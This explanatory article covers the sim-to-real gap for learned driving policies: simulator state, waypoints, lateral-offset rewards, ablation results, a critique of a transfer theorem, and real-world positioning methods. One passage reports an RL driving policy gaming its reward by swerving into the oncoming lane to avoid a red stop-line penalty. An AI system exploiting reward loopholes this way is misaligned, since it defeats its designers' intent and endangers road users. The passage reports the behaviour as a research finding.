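# The sim-to-real gap for driving policies, and why real-world waypoint supervision is often unavailable

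## How driving policies are trained in a simulator

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a driving policy trained in a simulator controls a physical car. A driving policy is a learned function, today nearly always a neural network, that maps what the car observes to what it should do next. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN of the late 1980s, a small network that predicted steering angles well enough to keep a vehicle in its lane on public roads.

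Many newer driving policies learn in a simulator, which stores exact values for things a real car can only estimate, such as its distance from the lane centre. It also stores the ideal path ahead, usually as a series of waypoints, which are points the car should pass through. Training methods rely heavily on these values, and this causes much of the difficulty policies have on real roads.

### The parts of a training run

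A driving simulator models a road, its traffic and one or more vehicles, and advances the model in steps of a fraction of a second. At each step the policy receives an observation, which may be a camera image or a short list of numbers such as speed and distance to the lane edge. It returns an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The simulator applies the action to its vehicle model, advances one step and produces the next observation.

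The simulator state is everything the program stores about its world, including exact positions, lane geometry and the identity of every object. Researchers also call it privileged information, because a real car has to estimate it. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard mathematical form of the loop, with a state s, an observation o that reveals only part of s, and a policy π(a | o) that gives the probability of each action a given o. The policy never receives s in that form, but in practice many developers give it large parts of s.

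How much information a policy receives in training depends partly on the simulator. CARLA, an open-source program built on the Unreal game engine, renders realistic streets and simulates cameras and laser scanners. Abstract simulators such as PufferDrive and Waymax are far faster because they skip the images and represent the world as lists of vehicles and lanes. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the complete state of such a simulator consists of boxes around the vehicles, the lines of the map and the colours of the traffic lights. Policies trained this way usually act on that state directly, but Yin et al. (2026) point out in *Pictura* that few or no on-board sensors could supply it.

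Driving policies are trained in episodes. In each episode, the policy drives from a starting position until a stopping condition is met. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, use a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. Each episode starts with 32 vehicles at least 15 metres apart on a random patch of the map, 200 metres on a side. Each vehicle has a route of up to eight waypoints. The simulation runs in steps of 0.1 seconds for 20, 30 or 40 seconds, so each vehicle makes between 200 and 400 decisions unless a crash removes it early. Other researchers also end the episode when the car strays too far from its path. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator, gives 2 to 3 metres as an example of the tolerance. This stopping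 rule requires the car's distance from the path at every step.

### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, developers record an expert driving and train the policy to reproduce the expert's actions from the same observations. In Kieto's *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), the expert was CARLA's own autopilot, which drives using simulator state. Kieto kept 448 recordings totaling 3.3 hours, most of them 30 seconds long, and trained a network with 1.36 million parameters to output the autopilot's throttle, brake and steering from camera images, laser-scanner data, speed readings and lane waypoints. On moments held out from the same recordings, the network's steering differed from the autopilot's by about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1.

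That close fit is weak evidence of driving ability because the recordings contain only situations that the expert got into. Once the policy drives, each small error puts the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where another error is more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions, and a policy that makes 20 decisions a second makes 1,200 in a minute. Kieto reports that the policy nonetheless drove for hours on empty simulated roads without a collision. This observation comes from informal runs with no logged benchmark, and the policy had waypoints computed from its exact position throughout.

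DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses the build-up of errors by letting the policy drive while an expert supplies the correct action for each situation that results. Human experts are expensive, but in a simulator, as Tampuu and colleagues describe, an algorithm with access to the true map can act as the expert at no cost per label.

Reinforcement learning does not use an expert. The policy tries actions, and a reward function written by the developers scores every step. Training adjusts the network to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes earlier rewards count for more than later ones. The Tartu reward adds 0.25 each time a vehicle reaches a waypoint and subtracts a penalty for each collision, with larger penalties at higher speeds. It also has smaller terms for comfort and for staying near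 the lane centre.

The policy optimises this formula exactly as the developers wrote it, including any loopholes. Sisask and colleagues penalised vehicles for crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about one in six of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the policy had swerved into the oncoming lane and driven around the line.

### Why developers train in simulation

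Reinforcement learning needs more driving experience than any test fleet could gather for a single experiment. One of the two Tartu policies trained on 630 years of simulated driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a real car to follow a lane, but notes that having to collect data in real time limits this approach to fairly simple tasks. The more obvious problem with training on a physical car is safety, because an untrained policy makes many mistakes.

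Simulation also lets developers create instructive situations on demand. These are rare on ordinary roads, even in carefully collected data. Kieto took care to balance left turns, right turns and straight runs across the recordings, but straight driving still made up 89% of the training examples, because a car spends most of any 30-second clip approaching or leaving a junction. In the Tartu environment, pedestrians cross both at crosswalks and elsewhere, and traffic lights change at random moments.

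Simulators also provide labels. To train or check a policy, developers need to know what was in each scene and where the car was within it. On a real road, somebody has to measure or annotate this, but a simulator already has it in memory.

### What the simulator supplies for free

CARLA's documentation shows how little effort the following take to obtain:

- The exact pose of the car, meaning its position and orientation. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, every sensor reading arrives with the sensor's true location and rotation. CARLA does simulate a satellite positioning receiver, but its noise settings all default to zero.
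- The lane centreline. In CARLA's *Maps and navigation*, a waypoint is a directed point in a lane that carries the lane's orientation, width and markings. One function call returns the lane-centre waypoint nearest to the car, and another steps along the lane by any chosen distance.
- A route. The planner in CARLA's *release 0.9.5* (2019) computes a path from a starting point to a set of target waypoints.
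- The lateral offset and heading error, which follow from the pose and the centreline by a line of arithmetic.
- The class of every object. CARLA tags each element of the world when the simulation starts, and its segmentation camera outputs those tags for every pixel, in 23 categories from road and lane marking to pedestrian and guard rail.

Developers freely use simulator state as input to driving policies. Delavari and colleagues found that policies that take numbers instead of images as input typically receive the car's position, heading and speed, and often its offset from the lane and the relative positions of nearby vehicles. Simulator state can also appear in inputs that look realistic. Kieto's camera images contained the green dots that the simulator draws to mark the lane ahead, which gave the network some route information.

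### Four jobs for a waypoint

Papers on driving use "waypoint" for points that enter training in four different ways, and whether they can be obtained on a real road depends on which kind is meant. The 2025 system of Steinecker and colleagues, from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, uses all four kinds. One network learns by reinforcement learning to follow a given path at a given speed, and a second network then learns to predict several seconds of the first network's driving at once.

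| Job | What happens to the points | In the Munich system |
|---|---|---|
| Route input | The policy receives them as part of its observation | The next 80 points of the path, one metre apart |
| Training label | Training compares the policy's prediction with them | The poses through which the first network drove in simulation, which the second network learns to reproduce |
| Reward reference | The reward formula measures the car's distance from them | The path from which the formula measures sideways deviation |
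| Policy output | A controller steers the car along them | 40 predicted points covering the next four seconds, which a conventional steering controller tracks |

A route input can be sparse because it mainly has to convey where to go. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) train policies that receive only a few widely spaced satellite coordinates, while the simulated expert they imitate plans along a dense route. The sparseness reduces performance. When the team supplied the previous, current and next target points instead of only the current one, and switched between targets earlier, the score on the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive rose from 87.3 to 89.3. Still, a real vehicle can obtain sparse route inputs, and Huang and colleagues take theirs from a GPS route provider.

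A route input can also be precise and still wrong. Kieto's waypoints lie exactly on the lane centre, but where the lane forks at a junction, the program follows the first branch on its list. The waypoints may therefore lead straight on while the autopilot in the recording turns left.

Labels and reward references leave less room for error. If the reference path lies half a metre to the right of where the car should drive, training will produce a policy that drives half a metre too far right, and the error won't show up in the training score.

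### Lateral offset and heading error

Lateral offset is the signed sideways distance from the car to a reference path. Many papers call it cross-track error. Take a straight path through the origin that points in the direction ψ, an angle measured anticlockwise from the x axis, with the y axis pointing left of x. For a car at (x, y) the offset is

e = −x sin ψ + y cos ψ

The formula gives the part of the car's position at right angles to the path, which is positive when the car is to the left. Suppose the path points 30 degrees to the left of the x axis and the car is at (5, 4) metres. Then e = −5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.866 = 0.96, so the car is about 0.96 metres left of the path.

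Real lanes bend and seldom pass through the origin, so a simulator first finds the point on the centreline nearest to the car, (x₀, y₀), and the lane's direction there, ψ. It then uses x − x₀ and y − y₀ in place of x and y. CARLA's nearest-waypoint call returns x₀, y₀ and ψ. CARLA's y axis points to the right, so the same formula gives positive values for a car on the right of the path.

The same calculation can be inverted to find the car's position from its offset. Kieto proposes testing how well a policy recovers from mistakes by starting the car at a chosen offset d from the lane centre, up to 3 metres on either side. This places the car at (x₀ − d sin ψ, y₀ + d cos ψ).

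Heading error is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction of the path. A policy needs both the heading error and the offset, because the offset gives the car's current position but not where it is going. A car on the centreline at 10 metres per second, with a heading error of 10 degrees, moves sideways at about 1.7 metres per second and will be out of a normal lane in roughly a second.

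### A reward built on lateral offset

Penalties for lateral deviation are among the most common terms in the rewards that Delavari and colleagues surveyed, along with collision and speed terms. The Munich path follower has a typical one. At each step the reward includes R × h(d), where d is the lateral deviation from the reference path and R is a weight, which has to be negative for the term to work as a penalty. The function h is

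h(d) = 0.25 × d² / 2 when the deviation is at most 1 metre, and

h(d) = 0.25 × (|d| − 0.5) beyond that.

A deviation of half a metre gives h = 0.03, the 0.96 metres of the worked example gives 0.12, and 2 metres gives 0.375. Up to a metre, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so small wobbles add little. Beyond that it grows only linearly, so a car far off the path does not get a penalty that outweighs the rest of the reward. The other terms reward progress along the path and penalise excess speed, strong acceleration, fast steering and abrupt changes in either command. There is no separate term for heading error, presumably because a car that points the wrong way soon drifts off the path.

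Other reward designs use the same quantities differently. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for rough terrain, rewards the policy for progress along its waypoints but reduces that reward as the lateral deviation grows. It also adds a bonus for alignment that falls to zero at a heading error of half a radian, about 29 degrees. The Tartu design rewards closeness to the centreline only while the vehicle points within 60 degrees of the road's direction.

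All of these formulas take the deviation d as an input, and d can be calculated only when the computer has both a reference path and the car's pose. The Munich team had both during training because its simulator generated the random paths and moved the virtual car along them. To run the system on a physical car, at speeds of up to about 40 kilometres per hour, the team recorded a path by driving the 1.9-kilometre test route by hand and fitted the car with a high-precision inertial and satellite positioning system to measure its pose.

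## Why a policy that works in simulation fails on a physical car

A physical car differs from a simulated one in what its sensors deliver (the observation gap) and in how it moves under the same commands (the dynamics gap). The roads and traffic around it also differ from those in training (the task gap). *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a review of 235 studies, uses a similar division into sensing, control and scene, where the scene includes other road users. Only 61 of those studies report more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and driving behaviour, so there is little evidence on how the gaps combine.

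Sim2Real-AD, which Huang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published in April 2026, allows some comparison. They trained a policy in CARLA by reinforcement learning and had it drive a full-size Ford E-Transit van without any training on real data. In simulation, they also tested versions of the policy with parts of the system removed.

### The observation gap

The Wisconsin policy first learned from a bird's-eye-view map that CARLA draws from simulator state, showing the road and all traffic in every direction. On the van, the map comes from a single forward-facing camera, so it covers only about 20 metres ahead and contains errors. When the team tested the policy in CARLA with camera-derived maps, 13 of 30 episodes ended with the car running a red light and 9 with a collision. The map layer for traffic lights barely overlapped with the true one. Huang and colleagues attribute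 both kinds of failure to the poorer maps, which is plausible, but they don't break down failures by type for the policy with exact maps.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a model car around an indoor track and ran the same tests in a simulated copy. One of their two driving systems detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. With one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, this system completed all eight simulated runs but failed four of eight real ones. When the researchers gave the planner the exact obstacle positions from motion-capture cameras around the track, all eight real runs succeeded, so the failures evidently came from detection rather than planning.

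The other system, a neural network that steers from camera images, showed the reverse pattern. It had been trained on about 180,000 real images, so the simulator was the unfamiliar environment. On the same track, it completed all five real runs and failed all five simulated ones. It also failed all five runs when it steered the real car using simulated images, which rules out the car's motion as the cause. In a different room, where the floor was another colour and the lane markings were thinner, it failed all three real runs and completed all three simulated ones.

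A simulator can therefore hide failures that occur on the road (false confidence) or produce failures that never occur there (false alarms), a distinction made in the 2026 review. Tests of the model car showed both problems on one track, depending on which sensor the driving system used.

### The dynamics gap

Training simulators often use a very simple vehicle model. The Munich path follower from the previous section learned on a kinematic bicycle model, which has one front and one rear wheel and moves exactly where the wheels point. A real car's tyres slip by an amount that depends on their temperature and pressure, the load and the road surface. Steinecker and colleagues consider it infeasible to model all of this accurately. In later work on rough terrain, they note that the mismatch between the model and the real vehicle matters little at low speed but can make the vehicle unstable as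 speed increases.

Differences in size and steering range can make a policy steer wrongly even without tyre slip. Suppose a policy outputs steering as a fraction of the maximum angle. The simulated car in the Wisconsin study has a wheelbase (the distance between its axles) of 2.875 metres and can turn its front wheels by up to 70 degrees. The van has a wheelbase of 3.67 metres and a maximum of 38.5 degrees. By geometry alone, a command of 0.1 sends the simulated car around a curve with a radius of 23 metres and the van around one of 55 metres. If the van received the simulated car's commands unchanged, it would run wide at every bend.

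Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how much a simulated twin of a physical model car differed from the car itself. They replayed identical steering commands on both, five times for each of six steering values. The twin's average turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions. The real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left, so the simulated radius for left turns was 45% too small. The researchers suspect that the twin had been calibrated on right turns.

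The on-board computer also contributes to this gap because it affects when and how the car reacts. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study with practitioners at several companies, reports one participant's observation that a network may behave differently after it is converted to run on the vehicle's limited hardware. Delay is also part of the problem, since a car moving at 10 metres per second travels an extra metre if it reacts 0.1 seconds late.

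### The task gap and other road users

A policy can also fail on new roads, even when its inputs and vehicle are the same as in training. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced the simulator of that name, reported that driving systems coped better with new weather than with a new town. *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) still describes poor performance in new towns as common, because road shapes, junctions and lane layouts differ. Its method discourages a policy from relying on features specific to its training town, and raised success rates in two unseen towns.

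The Wisconsin results show how large the effect can be. Huang and colleagues trained their policy only in CARLA's Town 2, a compact layout of single-lane roads, and tested it in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5, where success rates fell to between 0.00 and 0.10. The transferred version failed, and the original policy, which had exact maps and direct control of the simulated car, failed too. The original faced neither an observation gap nor a dynamics gap, so the new towns alone were enough to make it fail.

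*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the same group's paper on the policy that Sim2Real-AD uses, reports that this policy had an average success rate of 5.8% in the four unseen towns, compared with 6.8% for its predecessor, VLM-RL, and 14.3% for a method with a hand-written reward. *VLM-RL* (2024) had reported much higher success rates for the predecessor, 100% in Town 1 and 87% in Towns 3 and 5. The later tests surround the car with a dense mix of vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, which may explain part of the drop. A policy that scores well in an unseen town may therefore still do badly when the test changes.

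Other road users belong to the task gap because the policy has to handle them. The Wisconsin simulations include 20 motorcycles that follow other vehicles at a distance of 2 metres, 20 pedestrians who walk at random speeds between 0.8 and 1.5 metres per second, and 20 bicycles that travel at about 80% below the speed limit, or 10 kilometres per hour on a 50 kilometre-per-hour road. Many real cyclists ride at twice that speed. A policy that has only passed slow cyclists could start to overtake with too little room, even if it detected the cyclist perfectly and the car carried out every command.

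### The Sim2Real-AD ablation

Huang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a system to measure their contribution. They compared four versions of their policy on ten routes in Town 2 that the policy had not driven in training. A run counts as a success if the car completes the route without a collision or intervention.

| Version | Map the policy receives | What the policy controls | Success rate | Equivalent out of 30 |
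|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Exact, from simulator state | Steering and throttle | 0.57 | 17 |
| New action interface | Exact, from simulator state | Desired curvature and speed | 0.37 | 11 |
| Full system | Camera-derived, after extra training with such maps | Desired curvature and speed | 0.27 | 8 |
| Direct transfer | Camera-derived, no extra training | Steering and throttle | 0.20 | 6 |

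All four versions drove a simulated car, so the table does not measure the loss on a real vehicle. The fall from 0.57 to 0.37 came from adopting a new interface intended to narrow the sim-to-real gap. With this interface, the policy outputs a target curvature and speed, and a separate controller converts them into steering and throttle for whichever vehicle it is in. The controller lags somewhat behind the target speeds, and the team thinks better tuning could recover much of the drop.

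Of the results in the table, direct transfer comes closest to isolating the observation gap. That version kept its original controls and simulated car, and only the map changed. Its success rate fell from 0.57 to 0.20. On the van, it would also have faced the dynamics gap, so 0.20 is probably an optimistic estimate of the success rate without any remedy.

The evidence that the full system improves on direct transfer is weak. Huang and colleagues report a 35% relative gain, based on 8 successes in 30 episodes for the full system and a success rate of 0.20 for direct transfer. That rate would be 6 in 30 if counted the same way. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.07 to 0.08, so a difference of two successes could easily be chance. The drop from 17 successes to 8 is much harder to explain by chance. However, only the full system can run on the van, because the other versions need either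 exact maps or controls specific to the simulated car.

### How small errors grow in closed loop

A policy that drives in closed loop has to live with the consequences of its own errors. Suppose that a car should go straight but its actual path has a small constant curvature ε, and nothing corrects it. At speed v, the heading error after t seconds is vεt. The car therefore moves sideways at v × vεt, and adding this up over T seconds gives a lateral offset of about

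ε(vT)² / 2

On the simulated Wisconsin car, an error of 0.8 degrees at the front wheels is enough to cause a curvature error of ε = 0.005 per metre, which corresponds to a curve with a radius of 200 metres. At 10 metres per second, the car is 0.25 metres off after one second, with a heading error of about 3 degrees. After two seconds, it is 1 metre off and the heading error has doubled. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in just under two seconds.

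The offset grows with the square of the distance travelled, vT. At 15 kilometres per hour, the speed limit in the van's first tests, the same steering error produces an offset of only 17 centimetres in two seconds. This is one reason low-speed trials reveal little about the dynamics gap.

In normal driving, feedback corrects the error. The Wisconsin policy makes 20 decisions a second, and the car in the example drifts by less than a millimetre between decisions. Such feedback works well when the car knows its position. On the Munich test track, a conventional steering controller with precise positioning kept the real car within 2.9 centimetres of its planned path on average, even though the policy had been trained on the simple bicycle model.

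A policy that steers from camera images has to recognise that the car is off-centre or at an angle before it can correct its course. Recordings of good driving contain few views from a metre off-centre and at an angle, so an imitation-trained policy is prone to the build-up of errors described in the previous section. Reinforcement learning offers some protection because the policy makes mistakes in training and learns to recover. In the Wisconsin simulations, the car could stray up to 3 metres from the lane centre before an episode ended. But the policy learned to recover using simulated images, and a real camera adds its own errors in the same situations.

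Open-loop tests feed a policy recorded images regardless of what it does, so they cannot show how an error in one output affects the next input.

### Testing the transfer guarantee

Huang and colleagues also present a theorem that is supposed to limit how much performance a policy can lose on the real vehicle. Performance here means the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the previous section. In simplified form, the theorem is

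real return ≥ simulated return − C₁ε_seg − C₂ε_pid − C₃δ / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε_seg measures errors in the camera-derived map, and ε_pid is the largest curvature error of the low-level controller. The quantity δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of observations in the last phase of training and on the real road. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The discount factor γ is 0.98 in the Wisconsin experiments.

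The paper's appendix gives the constants:

- C₁ = L_r L_π / (1 − γ), where L_r and L_π are the most that the reward and the policy's output can change per unit of change in their inputs.
- C₂ = L_r v_max² T² / (2(1 − γ)), where v_max is the maximum speed and T the length of the drive.
- C₃ = 2R_max, where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step.

With γ = 0.98, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 2,500, so the last term is 5,000 R_max δ. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, the highest possible return is R_max/(1 − 0.98), or 50 R_max. The last term reaches that size when δ is 0.01, and the theorem then guarantees only that the real return will not fall below zero, which was already certain. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, which the paper also allows, the guarantee becomes uninformative when δ reaches 0.02.

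A total variation distance of 1% is so small that the best possible classifier, given a map equally likely to come from simulation or the real road, could identify its origin only 50.5% of the time. Rendered streets in Town 2 and winter streets in Madison surely differ by more than that, and the paper gives no estimate of δ.

The proof has a worse problem. It needs the largest difference between simulated and real observations in any single situation, but the final formula uses the overall difference, which is assumed to be at least as large and can be far smaller. Suppose the maps match perfectly except when a pedestrian stands at a crossing, where they differ completely, and this happens 1% of the time. The overall difference is then 0.01, but the difference in the situation that matters most is 1. Repairing the proof would mean requiring a close match in every situation, which is even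 harder to achieve.

A tighter bound helps only a little. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that older bounds of this type become useless when γ is close to 1 because they add the same probability error at every step, so the total exceeds 100% over a long drive. The paper's bound instead uses the probability that the two systems have not yet diverged, which is at least 0.99 to the power t after t steps with a 1% difference. The paper proves that no tighter bound of this kind is possible. At γ = 0.98, the bound still allows a loss of about a third of the maximum return if the difference is 1% in every situation, and roughly 70% if it is 5%.

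These figures describe the worst case, in which the car never recovers from a single deviation. Real cars usually do recover, so actual losses may be much smaller. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and that would require a far closer match between simulation and reality than anyone has demonstrated.

The other two terms are no better. The controller term uses the drift formula above, with T as the length of the whole drive. It overestimates drift because the formula leaves out all steering corrections. At the policy's maximum speed of 35 kilometres per hour, a curvature error of 0.005 per metre gives a lateral offset of 850 metres after one minute. The map term errs in the opposite direction, because it counts the immediate effect of each wrong action but ignores how that action changes where the car is afterwards. The paper also gives no values for L_r or L_π.

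### Whether the gaps are independent

The theorem's three terms are not fully independent, although Huang and colleagues describe them as independent sources of loss that developers can reduce separately. A poorer camera-derived map raises ε_seg and usually also moves the policy's observations further from those in training. They also write that the observation and dynamics gaps "compound each other" because a policy with unfamiliar inputs issues poor commands, which the vehicle then distorts. This may have happened in their own training, where learning was unstable when they first switched the policy to camera-derived maps and new controls at the same time, so they introduced the controls first and the maps later.

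The paper separately claims that the task gap is "largely orthogonal" to the other two. The theorem has no term for new roads or different traffic, so it could not have predicted the collapse in unseen towns. The collapse shows that the task gap alone can make a policy fail, but we can't tell from it whether the gaps add up, because a policy that already fails at least nine times in ten with perfect maps can hardly do worse when the maps degrade.

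The model car gives more direct evidence of interaction. When Lambertenghi and colleagues supplied exact obstacle positions, the paths of the simulated and real cars differed by 0.25 metres, down from 1.37 metres with the car's own detection. The simulated steering still had a large error, but a controller that knew where the car and the obstacles were could correct for it. Tests in the second room showed that the task and observation gaps can also overlap. The new track came with a new floor, lane markings and background, and the camera network failed every real run there, while the system with the depth sensor completed all of its runs.

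## Measuring lateral offset and waypoints on a real road

To calculate the lateral offset on a real road, developers have to measure the car's position and the reference path, both of which a simulator already stores. Some instrument has to locate the car, and a map, a camera or an earlier drive has to supply the path. An error in either one carries over into the offset. Waypoints in coordinates centred on the car also depend on the car's heading, because a program has to rotate every point from the map's axes into the car's.

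### How much error a lane allows

A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so a position error of 1 metre is too large for a useful measurement of lateral offset. If the car is 0.3 metres left of the centre and its measured position is 1 metre too far to the right, the computed offset puts it 0.7 metres right of the centre. A policy that corrects for this steers the car left, towards the nearer lane line. In training, a reward based on the same offset would favour this wrong correction.

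Heading errors matter more for waypoints further ahead. With a 1-degree error, a waypoint 20 metres ahead is displaced sideways by 0.35 metres (20 × tan 1°), and one 30 metres ahead by 0.52 metres.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the position and the path each have 0.10 metres of error, and the heading has 1 degree, which shifts a waypoint 20 metres ahead by 0.35 metres. That waypoint is then typically off by √(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.35²) = 0.38 metres. A receiver that cut the position error to 0.02 metres would reduce this only to 0.36 metres, so a better heading sensor would help this car far more.

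### Ordinary satellite positioning

A satellite receiver works out its position from its distances to several satellites, which it derives from the travel time of their radio signals. According to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*, smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under an open sky. Accuracy is worse near buildings, bridges and trees, which block or reflect the signals. An error of 4.9 metres is enough to place the car's measured position in the wrong lane.

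Better receivers reduce the error, but not enough to measure lateral offset reliably. An earlier version of *GPS Accuracy* reports that high-quality single-frequency receivers had horizontal errors within 2.168 metres 95% of the time from April to June 2016. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in every direction, the standard deviation in any one direction is about 0.89 metres, and the sideways error exceeds 0.8 metres more than a third of the time.

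GPS can meet its official standard and still be too coarse for a margin of 0.8 metres. The standard allows a horizontal error of up to 8 metres, 95% of the time, as a global average, which is ten times that margin. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks GPS against the standard every quarter, using data from 28 reference stations. The FAA's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025) concludes that GPS met every requirement the agency evaluated from July to September 2025.

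### RTK corrections and inertial sensors

Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) removes most of the error with a second receiver, the base station, at a location that surveyors have measured exactly. The base station measures the current error in the satellite signals and sends corrections to the car. The car's receiver also tracks the phase of the radio wave, which repeats about every 19 centimetres on the main civilian GPS frequency. To use the phase, the receiver must determine the whole number of waves between itself and each satellite. Engineers call a solution that determines these numbers a fix.

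With a fix, RTK is easily accurate enough for lane keeping. *ForVis* (2026), a dataset of drone flights in and above forests, used a current receiver with a specified horizontal error of 6 millimetres plus 1 millimetre per kilometre to the base station, or 1.6 centimetres at 10 kilometres. The error can be larger on a moving vehicle. *A Modular Architecture Design for Autonomous Driving Racing in Controlled Environments* (2025) reports about 12 centimetres on a closed circuit.

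Receivers lose the fix when something blocks the sky. The *ForVis* drones had reliable fixes over a meadow and above the treetops but only intermittent ones beneath the canopy, so *ForVis* did not use the fixes from beneath the canopy as a reference. RTK errors can also be large in cities. *UrbanV2X* (2025) reports a root-mean-square error of 15.0 metres in a static test in urban Hong Kong, using corrections from a public base station. A second base station on the roadside nearby reduced the error to 8.4 metres, still ten times the margin in the lane.

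Satellite positioning is sometimes unavailable. *Real-time loosely coupled GNSS and IMU integration via Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) uses a 2021 recording from a dense part of Hong Kong, in which ordinary satellite positioning was available for 42% of one loop and 39% of the next.

Accuracy figures may not reflect these gaps. *SeA-RVINS* (2026), which tests RTK with cameras and inertial sensors, separates availability, the share of moments with any valid position, from the fix rate, the share with an accepted fix. It calculates fix error only over the moments that have a fix. The test route has overpasses, high-rise buildings and dense foliage, and only about 10% of it is under open sky. The paper also excludes 16 minutes when the vehicle was stationary in an open car park, because they would have dominated the statistics. On such a route, an accuracy specification of 2 centimetres is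 of little use without the fix rate.

Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, can maintain the position estimate during short gaps, but their errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the sideways acceleration produces a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 2 metres after 20 seconds, the time a car at 10 metres per second takes to cross a 200-metre tunnel. Wheel-speed sensors and better instruments slow the drift.

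The estimated position can also jump when the corrections return. Zhang, Billet and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of RTK Augmentation and INS Integration on GNSS Positioning Accuracy*, tested several combinations of these sensors on inland waterways, where bridges interrupt the corrections. When RTK recovered after a bridge, the estimate jumped by more than 1 metre. On a road, such a jump would reach the policy as a sudden sideways displacement, and the policy could steer sharply to correct it.

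Inertial sensors are also important for measuring heading. A car at 10 metres per second with ten fixes a second moves 1 metre between fixes. If each fix has an independent sideways error of 2 centimetres, the direction between consecutive fixes is off by about 1.6 degrees, which is too much for waypoints 20 metres ahead. An inertial unit measures rotation directly, and some research vehicles carry two antennas to measure heading.

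Dual-frequency receivers now sell for hundreds of dollars, and the *ForVis* drones carry one, so the claim in *GPS Accuracy* that cost and size limit their use is becoming outdated. But an inertial system that stays accurate through a long tunnel can cost tens of thousands. The car also needs its own base station or a correction service. Galileo, the European satellite system, broadcasts free corrections that aim for a horizontal error of 15 centimetres, 68% of the time, for stationary receivers.

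### Matching sensor data to a map

A car can also find its position by comparing its surroundings with a stored map. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures the distance to nearby surfaces and the brightness of their reflections. A program then shifts and rotates the current scan until it best fits the map, which gives the car's position and heading. Jesse Levinson and Sebastian Thrun reported errors of around 10 centimetres with this method in 2010.

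Lidar matching works well on streets between tall buildings, where satellite positioning is worst, because the buildings give it many surfaces to match. It works less well where places look alike. In a long tunnel with smooth walls, a scan determines the sideways position well but the distance along the tunnel poorly. Snow hides the road surface, and ploughed banks add shapes that are not in the map. Cameras are cheaper than lidar and can do the same kind of matching, but changes in light and season affect them more.

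All of this requires a map made beforehand with good positioning. Cities can also install radio beacons. *UrbanV2X* placed three short-range beacons at a roundabout and found them highly accurate within their range, but a car can use them only where they are installed.

### Where the reference path comes from

Lateral offset is measured from a reference path, so even a perfect position is not enough to calculate it. One source for the path is a high-definition map, which stores the lane centrelines, the lane edges and the connections between lanes. Survey vehicles collect the data with lidar and precise positioning, and staff check the result. The map must then be updated when roadworks move lanes or crews repaint lines in new places. If it is out of date, the car may be in the wrong place even when it measures its offset from the old centreline to the centimetre.

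Public maps cost far less but contain less detail. OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, usually represents an undivided road as a single line. On such a road with two 3.5-metre lanes, each lane centre lies 1.75 metres from that line. For *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022), Pahk, Shim and colleagues started from OpenStreetMap to build a virtual copy of a proving ground in Daegu, South Korea. They corrected its coordinates with their own satellite measurements and added lane widths and slopes from the proving ground's published information. Doing this for a whole city would be a big job.

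A camera can measure the offset without any global position, because the offset is relative to the lane. Suppose a car's centre is 1.45 metres from the line on its left and 2.05 metres from the line on its right. The lane is then 3.5 metres wide, and the car is (2.05 − 1.45) / 2 = 0.30 metres left of the centre. Pahk and colleagues made a real Hyundai Ioniq follow a lane in a similar way. A neural network labelled the pixels of the lane lines, a program transformed them into a top-down view and calculated points along the lane centre, and a controller steered towards those points. The car also carried an RTK receiver with a stated error of 1 centimetre plus one part per million (the radius that contains half of the readings), but the team used it only to check the car's trajectory.

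Even on a proving ground, lane markings provide little visual information for lane detection. In the team's virtual copy of the proving ground, the lines are 12.5 centimetres wide, with dashes 4.5 metres long and gaps of 4 metres. At 20 metres, a line this wide covers about three pixels of the camera's 808-pixel-wide image. The program also has to fill in the gaps, which make up nearly half the length of each dashed line.

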